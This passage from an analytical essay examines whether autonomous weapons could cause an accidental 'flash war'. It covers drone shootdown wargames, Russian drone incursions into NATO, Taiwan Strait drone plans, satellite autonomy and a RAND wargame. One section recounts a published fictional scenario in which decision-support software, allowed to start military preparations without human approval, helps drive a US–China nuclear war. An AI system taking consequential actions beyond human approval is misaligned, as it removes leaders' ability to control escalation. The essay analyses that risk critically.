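Autocrats may be more willing to let machines carry out their threats. Leys cites Horowitz's argument that rulers who fear a coup may prefer machines to soldiers. Robert Work said in 2015 that authoritarian governments which distrust their own people would "naturally gravitate" towards total automation. But a ruler who replaces disloyal soldiers with machines gains control, whereas committing to a threat requires him to give up control over whether it is carried out. He could easily want the machines and still refuse to make that commitment.

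Automatic commitments are most dangerous when both sides make them. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still swerve. Suppose two countries hold reefs 15 kilometres apart, and each sets its weapons to fire on any armed foreign vessel within 10 kilometres of its own reef. Either rule alone might keep the other country's boats away. With both in force, there is a strip five kilometres wide between the reefs where each country's weapons would fire on the other's armed patrols.

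Whichever country announces its zone first can make the other choose between staying out and being shot at, so both have a reason to hurry. If they switch on their zones at about the same time, they may not learn of each other's rules until their boats meet in the strip. A government that was bluffing when it said it couldn't turn its weapons off could then turn them off to avoid a fight.

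## Drone losses and drone incidents short of war

If one country's boat sinks another's, the government that lost it still has to decide whether to fight over it. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone that had strayed in from Syria. It was apparently Russian, but Moscow denied losing one and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet. One of the jet's two crew members died, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

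Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used these two cases to introduce the claim that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, argues that when nobody is dead or captured, leaders and the public are less angry and feel less need to destroy the weapon responsible before it fires again. He adds that a drone usually costs less to replace and that a government can more easily keep quiet about losing one. If he is right, the fourth step of the flash-war argument is doubtful, because governments would seldom go to war over a few wrecked machines.

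### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

To test the claim, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

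| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover wreckage or bodies | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a Predator drone preferred diplomatic protests and shows of force. An army officer on one of these teams said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Price seems to have mattered little. The teams that lost an MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned its price, although it costs about four times as much as a Predator.

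The three teams that recommended strikes were the same three that lost crews, which would happen only about one time in 35 if the type of aircraft made no difference. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. The difference remained when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived, so it was not only a reaction to death.

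The participants were officers and other military staff, and a president might worry more about voters. Nobody played Katunia, so the teams never had to deal with its reply. The drone teams were also responding to the loss of only one remotely piloted drone, and Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting drones down. One drone team planned to escort future flights with fighter jets and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. That would put pilots back in danger, and the next aircraft shot down might be a crewed one, a loss that the other teams answered with strikes.

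### Three American losses

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the sea about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines, while the survey ship that had launched it was preparing to pick it up. The glider followed a programmed course and collected data such as water temperature. The Americans saw the crew take it, so they knew immediately who was responsible. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later.

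Iran caused a far more dangerous incident on 20 June 2019 when it shot down a US Navy Global Hawk. The drone cost about $130 million, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) argues that the absence of a crew kept the shootdown from starting a wider war. Donald Trump also told reporters at the time that a pilot aboard "would have made a big, big difference". Yet he approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries before calling them off that night. He said a general had told him that about 150 people might die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

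An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a nearby American patrol plane with 35 people aboard but chose not to. If that is true, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more willing to fire and the United States less eager to retaliate.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the Pentagon, they dumped fuel on it and one hit its propeller, so its remote pilots had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The Pentagon then released video from the drone that showed a fighter spraying fuel as it approached and, once the picture returned after cutting out, a bent propeller blade. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone on 15 March, and American drone flights continued.

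In all three cases, people on both sides made the main decisions and had hours or days to decide how to respond. The cases fit Lin-Greenberg's theory, but governments often hold back after losing people too. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 aboard. The United States sent a large naval force to the area but never attacked. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. That didn't lead to fighting either. Since most crises over lost aircraft end without a war, three peaceful endings are only weak evidence that having no crew aboard the drones prevented one.

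### More incidents, each of them milder

Leys expected governments to send machines where they would not send pilots, and rivals may also shoot at machines more readily. Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking more risks when they are protected from the consequences. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, although the resulting clashes have not necessarily escalated.

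Suppose that two countries have ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. That is an average of 0.1 wars a year. They then switch to drones, which halves the chance per incident to 0.5 per cent but triples the number of incidents to 30. The average rises by half, to 0.15 wars a year, even though each incident is less dangerous.

Switching to drones makes war less likely only if the danger per incident falls by a larger factor than the number of incidents rises. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) adds more surveys and historical cases to his earlier research. According to Amer Alnajar's review of the book, officers in one survey were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian drone as an equally threatening crewed jet. If real officers behaved that way, and governments also flew twice as many missions, there would be ten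 times as many shootdowns, and the risk of war would fall only if each one were less than a tenth as dangerous as the shootdown of a crewed jet.

The wargames can't establish a drop that large. Even if half of all teams would order strikes over a lost drone, four teams in a row would hold back about 6 per cent of the time. Alnajar's main objection is that the book never weighs "more frequent" against "less escalatory" to judge the effect on total violence. The gap is serious because Lin-Greenberg also suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports, and whether that is wise depends on the total effect.

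### Drones over NATO territory

Uncrewed weapons from the war in Ukraine have crossed into countries at peace many times. Frederic Lemieux, a professor, used media reports, NATO statements and an American research institute's assessments to count the airspace violations that NATO members attributed to Russia. His figures, reported in EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila, ukazuje analýza dat* (2026), include some violations by crewed aircraft.

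| Year | Violations attributed to Russia |
|---|---:|
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 6 |
| 2025 | 18 |
| 2026, to 20 November | 25 |

Russia has been launching far more drones, so accidents could explain the rise even though it looks like moral hazard. Russia sent more than 1,900 drones at Ukraine in a single week of November 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. If one in 1,000 strayed into a NATO country by accident, that would be about 100 a year at the same pace, or four times as many violations as Lemieux counted. The totals also depend on the counting method. Lemieux places 20 of the 2026 incidents in Romania's airspace, whereas the Romanian defence ministry had counted 35 drone entries by mid-October.

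None of the 58 incidents led to a war between Russia and NATO. But if each had carried a 1 per cent risk of war, there would still have been a 56 per cent chance that none of them led to one. At 25 incidents a year, the same risk would give about a 22 per cent chance of war every year. The true risk may be far lower, but 58 incidents are too few to prove it.

Most of the long-range drones in these incidents follow a route programmed before launch and steer by satellite navigation. They don't choose new targets on the way. Jamming or false navigation signals can send them into the wrong country, which makes it hard to tell whether a drone was ordered across a border or strayed there by accident.

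On the night of 9 September 2025, 21 drones flew into Poland, and airports in Warsaw, Rzeszów and Lublin closed. Russia launched more than 400 drones at Ukraine that night. If one drone in 1,000 strayed at random, fewer than one would be expected to reach Poland, so unrelated faults can't explain 21. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus, which some of the drones had crossed, said that jamming had sent them off course. Jamming could have affected many drones at once, so the number alone doesn't show whether the incursion was deliberate. Many of the drones were unarmed decoys. These would suit a test of Poland's defences, but Russia also uses them routinely against Ukraine.

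Polish and Dutch pilots shot down at least three drones. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets a member request them when it feels threatened. The alliance sent more aircraft to its eastern border but did not attack the launch sites. The drones had killed nobody, and NATO could defend its airspace without firing into Russia or Belarus. The damage to one house apparently came from a missile that a Polish jet had fired at a drone.

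Later that month three Russian fighters flew over Estonia for about 12 minutes. NATO pilots intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, as MIT News notes. This supports the idea that soldiers fire more readily at drones, though the jets were also easier to identify and were not flying a warhead into a target.

Later incidents caused more harm. In May 2026 a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people. On 30 July a Russian cruise missile flew about 100 kilometres into Poland and exploded in a field near Lublin. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian missile lands in Poland during Ukraine strikes*, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said the missile had posed no direct threat and that Polish forces would have intercepted it if it had flown further. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish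 airspace* that NATO ambassadors met in August and declared that Russia bore "full responsibility" for the violations. The ambassadors could assign blame without establishing whether anyone in Moscow had ordered each flight.

### Weapons from the wrong country

In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders, who had examined the wreckage and radar data, thought it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target. If NATO had followed a rule of retaliating within minutes against the most likely culprit, it would have punished Russia for a missile that Ukraine had probably fired.

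In 2026 Ukrainian drones bound for Russian oil ports on the Baltic repeatedly came down in Finland and the Baltic states. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station in March. Another, apparently also Ukrainian, exploded at a Latvian oil depot in May, and Latvia's defence minister resigned. On 19 May a Romanian pilot on a NATO patrol shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. NATO had probably destroyed a weapon belonging to a country it supports, but the incident did not escalate.

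Moscow accused Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover, while Kyiv said that Russian jamming had diverted some of its drones. Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* reports that NATO governments mostly blamed Russia for starting the war, and that the stray drones contributed to the fall of Latvia's government. The political damage stayed inside Latvia because neither Latvia nor Ukraine wanted a quarrel. A similar drone from a hostile country could have led to a much angrier response.

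Sometimes nobody can say whose drone it is. Reported drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for nearly four hours in September 2025 and later disrupted airports in Munich and Brussels. In December, five unidentified drones reportedly flew over Île Longue, the base for France's nuclear-armed submarines. Danish leaders said they could not rule out Russia, which denied involvement. Governments published little evidence of who had flown the drones or how, and some of the sightings across Europe may have been ordinary aircraft or lights. Lemieux counts France among the countries whose airspace Russia violated in 2025, so at least some of his attributions may rest on suspicion.

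On 11 November 2026, a drone of unknown origin crossed all three Baltic states while residents took shelter, according to UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone*. NATO pilots twice tried and failed to shoot it down over Lithuania, according to the headline of Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

### When the target is not a drone

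Lin-Greenberg's theory concerns how a government responds to losing a drone, and is much less reassuring about what a drone can destroy. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and days later Ukraine attacked another near Orsk, roughly 1,500 kilometres from territory it held. Both stations help warn Moscow of nuclear attack. Russia's published nuclear policy listed an attack on sites essential to nuclear retaliation as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons, and American officials told Kyiv they were worried.

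Posen had described this danger in 1991, when he wrote about conventional attacks that weaken a country's nuclear warning system. The damage did not lead to nuclear escalation. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had other radars and satellites that could show whether American missiles were coming. The same damage during a direct confrontation with the United States would have been far more alarming.

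On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into the country in lorries. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. Some of the aircraft hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Remote pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile networks, and the security service said that software could keep a drone on its route if the signal failed. Nobody disputed who was responsible, because Ukraine claimed the operation and said it had planned it for 18 months.

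Within days of the attack with smuggled drones, Russia launched heavy drone and missile attacks on Ukrainian cities and called them retaliation. It had been bombarding those cities for years, so nobody can tell which attacks were a response and which it would have launched anyway. It did not use nuclear weapons. The smuggled drones had cost very little, but that did not make the attack any less serious for Russia.

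### Poland in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, three objects came down in south-east Poland during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. British and French troops were exercising in the country at the time. Early reports identified one object as a Kh-101 cruise missile and described the others as a suspected second missile and a suspected jet-powered drone (News, *Allies stand with Poland after airspace breach by Russia*, 2026). Up to 12 days later, Polish prosecutors concluded that all three were Kh-101s from a Russian factory (The Korea Times, *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles, drones before they land*, 2026).

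Knowing which factory had made the missiles did not explain why they had landed in Poland. Tusk called the incident a deliberate provocation. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, judged that Russia had timed it to coincide with the exercises. Around the same time, Trump said that Putin had been landing drones and "a couple of little missiles, by mistake" in Poland, as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian unmanned aerial vehicle violates Polish airspace days after missile incursion*. The leaders of the United States and Poland disagreed in public about intent, even though the two countries are allies and could share intelligence.

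Two days after the missiles fell, another object entered Polish airspace. Commanders authorised their forces to shoot it down, but when it turned east they let it leave, because the wreckage might have caused damage on the ground. Software authorised to destroy any intruder might have fired.

Poland then proposed that NATO shoot down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine, before they reached the border. Nicușor Dan, the Romanian president, said this would mean a state of war with Russia (Antena 3, *Finlanda și Islanda susțin propunerea Poloniei ca NATO să doboare rachetele rusești*). Katola (2026) reported on 2 December, in *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right to down*, that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, backed Poland's right to do it, probably in coordination with Kyiv. Rubio also warned that day that the war could spread. NATO's secretary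 general, Mark Rutte, said there was no consensus.

The interceptions would still destroy only machines, but Dan objected to where they would take place. His objection exposes a limit of the wargames, which varied the crew but not the location. A series of incidents can also change what governments will accept, even if they let each one pass. Poland now plans a no-fly zone along its border with Ukraine by early 2027 and looser rules for intercepting unidentified drones and missiles.

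These incidents are good evidence that governments can absorb many drone losses and airspace violations without going to war, at least when casualties are few. They provide little evidence about machines that return each other's fire, because pilots and commanders made nearly every decision to shoot and the intruding drones did not shoot back. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question. The officers in his study had half an hour to decide how to respond to the loss of one Predator. After a fast exchange between two fleets, by contrast, leaders might not hear of the fighting until dozens of boats had sunk and a crewed ship had been hit.

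## The Western Pacific and orbit

Writers who ask where a flash war might start most often name the waters around Taiwan and the orbits above them. Rival forces already operate close to each other in both places during peacetime, and the number of machines there is growing. At sea, a weapon can reach a nearby target within seconds. Most objects in orbit take hours to change course, but jamming can affect them almost instantly.

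### Drones for the Taiwan Strait

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, wants to meet a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with masses of uncrewed weapons. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* quotes him as saying he would "turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" to delay the invaders for a month while he prepared everything else. In 2026 he told Congress he had coined the phrase "inadvertently", according to Defense Daily's *INDOPACOM Commander Praises LUCAS And MEROPS Drones*.

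The Pentagon's main effort to buy such weapons was Replicator, which it launched in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable systems within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who said only hundreds had reached the forces by that deadline. Responsible Statecraft, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, attributed the shortfall to unreliable or unfinished drones and a lack of software that could command large, mixed groups of them. That software matters most for a flash war because a swarm, unlike a remotely piloted drone, needs it to coordinate its own attack.

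A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, has since absorbed Replicator. The Pentagon asked Congress for nearly $54 billion for the group in 2027, up from $226 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

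Most of the weapons have gone to regions other than the Western Pacific. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that American forces in the Middle East received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels in 2026, while deliveries to the Pacific were still planned. Another programme is meant to supply hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2027. An analyst quoted in Airforce Technology's *Pentagon must consider force structure in mass drone rollout* expects most of them to be small enough for one soldier to carry, which would make it hard for them to cross a strait.

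Taiwan has its own version of the plan. Its armed forces want more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,300 drone boats, according to Hindustan Times' *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China*. The budget for these is $7 billion over six years, and some new drone units are still waiting for drones. Japan set aside about ¥100 billion in its 2026 budget for SHIELD, a coastal defence meant to combine thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles by March 2028.

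China has converted old J-6 fighters into drones, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it showed uncrewed combat aircraft, boats and large submersibles. The parade showed what China can build, but revealed little about how many of these weapons it has fielded or which decisions they are allowed to make themselves. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) found that Chinese military experts take the American plan seriously, although a defence ministry spokesman said its advocates "should prepare to burn in hell". The experts suggest answering it with shipborne lasers, electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. Electronic warfare would give the drones' owners a reason to delegate more decisions to them, because a drone that has lost its radio link must either decide for itself or abandon its mission.

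Underwater weapons face that choice even without jamming. A submersible gives away its position by transmitting, so it has to do much of its work alone. In a two-day wargame in November 2025, the Atlantic Council found long-range submersibles useful for surveillance and for swarming attacks in chokepoints, but vulnerable in the shallow, narrow waters of the strait. *Pentagon's Asia commander seeks funds to deter China on Taiwan* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Paparo has also asked for money for the Hammerhead, a mine moored to the seabed that launches a torpedo when its sensors detect a threat. No person approves the launch, but a mine stays where its owner put it, so a minefield can sink a ship without starting an exchange between machines.

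### Minutes across the strait, seconds within sight

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The table compares that with three shorter distances: the 44 kilometres (24 nautical miles) at which Taiwan's ships begin to shadow Chinese ones, roughly the gap between Taiwan's outermost islets off Kinmen and the Chinese city of Xiamen, and the distance between two boats in plain sight of each other.

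| Distance | Missile at 1 km a second | Drone at 50 m a second | Boat at 20 m a second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 130 km | 2 min 10 s | 43 min | 1 h 48 min |
| 44 km | 44 s | 15 min | 37 min |
| 5 km | 5 s | 1 min 40 s | 4 min 10 s |
| 500 m | 0.5 s | 10 s | 25 s |

An officer who needs two minutes to make sense of a report would have just enough time against a fast missile from the far shore, and plenty against a drone. From 500 metres away, even the slow boat would arrive before the officer had understood the report. The width of the strait therefore matters less than how close the two sides' machines come to each other in ordinary times, and ships that shadow each other can stay close for hours. If uncrewed boats took over the shadowing, they would spend much of their time at the range in the bottom row of the table.

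The hellscape would come after China's leaders had chosen war, so the risk lies in launching the drones too early. Ian Easton of the US Naval War College told the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, that a surprise attack on key units could leave Taiwan with small raids instead of decisive swarms. That gives Taiwan a reason to launch at the first sign of an invasion, and a large exercise can look like an invasion. In December 2025, China sent ships and aircraft around Taiwan for two days and fired rockets into nearby waters.

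### Who may shoot at a drone

On 17 January 2026 a Chinese reconnaissance drone flew over the Taiwan-held Pratas Islands, more than 400 kilometres from Taiwan's main island. Reuters' *Taiwan says Chinese drone made ‘provocative’ flight over South China Sea island* (2026) reports that it spent eight minutes in Taiwan's airspace, while the ministry's timeline in Fan (2026), *Chinese drone enters Pratas airspace*, gives four. The drone left after Taiwan broadcast radio warnings. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a government-funded defence institute in Taipei, thought China was testing Taiwan's rules of engagement. China learned little about Taiwan's restraint, because the drone flew above the range of the garrison's weapons.

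Taiwan responded to the Pratas flight much more mildly than its declared threshold implied. In October 2022 its defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that Taiwan would regard any Chinese aircraft or drone entering its airspace as a first strike. A month earlier Taiwanese soldiers had shot down a civilian drone near Kinmen, under a procedure that required them to warn a drone, report it and try to drive it off before firing. By Chiu's standard the Pratas flight was a first strike, but Taiwan answered it with a broadcast and a statement to the press. Officials can leave a threat unenforced without withdrawing it, whereas software that enforced the threshold as Chiu stated it would have fired at any Chinese aircraft or drone that entered the airspace within range.

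Japan relaxed its rules in February 2023 to let its forces shoot at uncrewed aircraft that violate its airspace and endanger air traffic or people on the ground, even when those forces are not acting in self-defence. When Japanese media reported in 2013 that Tokyo was considering shooting down intruding drones, China's defence ministry said that doing so would be an act of war. The two positions have not led to a clash, partly because Japan has generally sent crewed fighters to watch Chinese drones near its southern islands. American rules let commanders respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but the details are secret. China says little about drones, though its 2021 coast guard law permits crews to use weapons against foreigners who infringe China's sovereignty at sea, and China claims most of the South China Sea.

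Crews in these waters regularly do things that a cautious program could classify as an attack. In June 2026 a Chinese coast guard ship near Pratas sped up, turned sharply and "forced its way" into restricted waters, the second standoff there in two weeks (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan, China coast guards in renewed standoff near Pratas*). A day later Taiwan accused a Chinese coast guard ship and a survey ship of the first coordinated operation of its kind (Blanchard, 2026, *Chinese research vessel approaches Pratas Islands*). In December 2025 Chinese carrier jets pointed their radars at Japanese fighters near Okinawa, which a pilot may do to search for aircraft or to aim a missile. In August 2025 two Chinese ships collided with each other while chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal. Nobody opened fire in any of these encounters, and in each one people were there to judge what the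 other side was doing.

The Western Pacific therefore lacks the first of the five steps. No government there has said that its patrol boats or attack drones may fire at those of a rival without approval, and most of the weapons that could do so are still on order. If that changed, the second step would follow almost automatically at close range. Whether the machines would then escalate depends on rules of engagement that nobody outside each navy can read. The region is most dangerous at the fourth step, because China claims Taiwan as its own territory and Japan and the Philippines both have defence treaties with the United States, though a drone lost over Pratas may be easy to ignore.

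### Forty-five minutes from a collision to a war

Software could hurry two governments into a war even if it can't fire weapons. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes how this happens in a fictional US–China war set in May 2024. Each country has software that sifts intelligence and recommends actions to its leaders, called EARS in the United States and AMAS in China. Neither can fire a weapon, but China has let AMAS start preparations in logistics, cyber operations, space and energy without human approval.

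| Local time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel, which sinks with secret weapons aboard |
| 04:45 | An American carrier group enters the area |
| 04:47 | EARS reports cyber intrusions, Chinese satellites manoeuvring and power rising at railgun sites |
| 05:05 | AMAS reports a surge of messages between American headquarters |
| 05:15 | American leaders order a show of force |
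| 05:20 | Chinese leaders authorise a pre-emptive strike |
| 05:20:07 | EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 06:24 | The nuclear exchange is over and millions are dead |

EARS and AMAS form a loop. EARS detects preparations that AMAS has started, American officials confer about them, and AMAS treats the officials' messages as a sign that an attack is coming. Stopping to think usually makes a crisis safer, but here it gives the other side more evidence of war. A law requiring a person to approve every shot would have made no difference, because people did approve every shot.

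The plot works only if leaders act on advice they can't check. As evidence that they might, Price and colleagues describe Man Group, an investment firm that isolated a trading program because its engineers couldn't explain the trades, then adopted it after tests showed steady profits. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a firm can check a program against thousands of trades, while a government would have hardly any wars to check EARS against.

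In the story, Chinese leaders also choose war with the United States within five minutes of the American order, whereas Kennedy took six days to announce a blockade of Cuba. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that people remain central to managing a crisis even when algorithms assist them. It found that gaps in what each side knows about the other's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once they are already fighting below the nuclear level. Price and colleagues thought the war in their scenario would probably not have happened if both systems had advised leaders to contact the other side. The scenario is most useful as a warning about automatic preparations, which seem harmless to the government that permits them because no weapons are fired.

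### Slow satellites and instant interference

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.7 kilometres a second and circles the earth in roughly 90 minutes, but moving it to a different path takes a lot of time or fuel. Changing its speed by one metre a second puts it about 16 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been after one lap (three times the change in speed, multiplied by the time the lap takes). Tilting its orbit by ten degrees takes a change of about 1.3 kilometres a second, far more than most satellites carry fuel for. Rivals with good radars and telescopes can therefore often see a threatening move hours before it brings one satellite near another. A missile fired from the ground reaches low orbit within minutes, but takes hours to reach the communications and warning satellites 36,000 kilometres up.

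Other attacks reach their targets almost instantly. A jammer drowns out a signal as soon as somebody switches it on, and a laser can dazzle a camera for as long as it has a clear line to it. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. They also cut off remote control of thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments did not publicly blame Russia until May.

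These quick attacks are also the ones armed forces use. The Secure World Foundation, an American group that surveys counterspace weapons every year, found in 2025 that militaries were using only non-destructive ones in current operations. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed a satellite in a test, but always one of their own. Years of jamming around Ukraine and in the Middle East have not started a war in space. This is evidence against the fourth step in cases where the damage is temporary and the victim has other satellites.

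### Close approaches

Satellites need some autonomy because people often can't reach them. A single ground station can contact a satellite in low orbit for about ten minutes at a time, so an operator with only one station is out of contact for most of each orbit. Relay satellites and extra stations shorten the gap, but there are now too many objects to avoid for people to control every satellite manually. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which plan their own manoeuvres, dodged other objects more than 140,000 times in the six months to May 2025.

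Satellites that avoid collisions autonomously can alarm other operators even when they have no hostile purpose. China told the United Nations in December 2021 that its space station, which had three astronauts aboard, had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. It said that on the second occasion the satellite kept manoeuvring and nobody could predict its next move. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of a collision.

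Two satellites trying to avoid each other can also steer into a collision, like people who meet in a corridor and step to the same side. To avoid this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that NASA's spacecraft would normally hold their course and Starlink satellites would move. Rivals would find it harder to agree on who gives way, because a military satellite that always moves aside is easy to force off its course.

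Intent is harder to judge when the approach is deliberate. A satellite that flies up to another may be there to photograph, repair, refuel or disable it, and the same robotic arm can do more than one of these. In January 2022 China's Shijian-21 took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit. This cleared away debris, but it also showed that China could move a satellite it did not control. The United States also has satellites that inspect others at close range, and in 2020 it complained that two Russian ones were following an American spy satellite.

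As in the strait, the time available depends on distance. A satellite approaching at one metre a second takes almost three hours to cross 10 kilometres, but less than two minutes to cross the last 100 metres. A government that waits until then to decide may want its satellite to defend itself. No government is known to let a satellite attack a nearby one without approval, so the first step is missing in orbit too. Moving away also remains a safer automatic response than striking.

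### Warning satellites and interceptors

Some satellites serve nuclear and conventional forces at once. American infrared satellites detect nuclear missiles aimed at the United States and the shorter-range missiles that China would fire at bases in Japan or Guam. One family of communications satellites can carry both a president's nuclear orders and messages for troops in a conventional battle. In a war over Taiwan, China would have a conventional reason to blind the infrared satellites and jam the communications satellites. Washington could interpret these attacks as preparation for a nuclear strike, much as Posen feared Moscow would if NATO destroyed Soviet radars. Under the American nuclear policy of 2018, an attack on warning or command systems could justify a nuclear response.

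Spreading the work over more satellites reduces this danger. The Pentagon has begun to launch large numbers of small satellites to track missiles and relay data, and losing one of hundreds should cause less alarm than losing one of six. The protection is weaker against a cyberattack, which could disable every satellite that runs the same software.

Space-based interceptors could supply the missing first step. Donald Trump ordered their development in January 2025 as part of the missile shield now called Golden Dome. In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a constellation able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. The Space Force awarded its first small prototype contracts that November.

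These interceptors would have to hit a missile while its engines were burning. Suppose the burn lasts three minutes and sensors need 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out the missile's path. An interceptor averaging 6 kilometres a second could then reach a missile 810 kilometres away. If an officer takes one minute to approve the shot, the range drops to 450 kilometres. The number of interceptors needed in orbit grows roughly with the inverse square of their range, so allowing that minute would more than triple it. The added expense would create strong pressure to automate the approval.

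An automatic interceptor could mistake a rocket carrying a satellite, or even astronauts, for an attack. Governments can lower that risk by announcing launches in advance, though an attacker could make a false announcement. The constellation would also be a tempting target. Each interceptor is within reach of a given launch site for only a few minutes at a time, so an attacker would need to disable only those about to pass overhead. An American commander who saw several fail together in a crisis would have minutes to decide whether a nuclear war had begun. The cause could be something other than an attack, such as a solar storm. One in February 2022 brought down nearly 40 new Starlink satellites within days of their launch.

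## Wargames, history and the case against a flash war

No two fleets of armed machines have ever fought by mistake, so nobody has seen how governments would respond. Researchers have tried to study this by putting people in invented crises and recording what they do. Historians have studied how real wars began, and several of the best-known historians doubt that any began by accident.

### RAND's game in East Asia

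*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in a future in which China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. All of them have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Huh Wong, who led the study, said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

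Players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The Chinese side had a central AI called Laoshi, which advised its commanders. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published an account of the main moves in December 2020.

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
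| The United States and Japan exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences fully autonomous | China watches and does nothing |
| On its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China starts unrestricted submarine operations and tries to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
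| The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines | China shoots down uncrewed aircraft |
| The United States and Japan sink a Chinese submarine with a crew | The first people die |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

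Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Something like that happened for a while, but the first deaths "really raised the temperature", she said. This fits Lin-Greenberg's games, in which teams recommended strikes after losing a crew but not after losing a drone. RAND's game also suggests how attacks on machines can lead to attacks on people. The Chinese side may have seen little risk in sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft, but those attacks persuaded its opponents to sink a submarine with people aboard.

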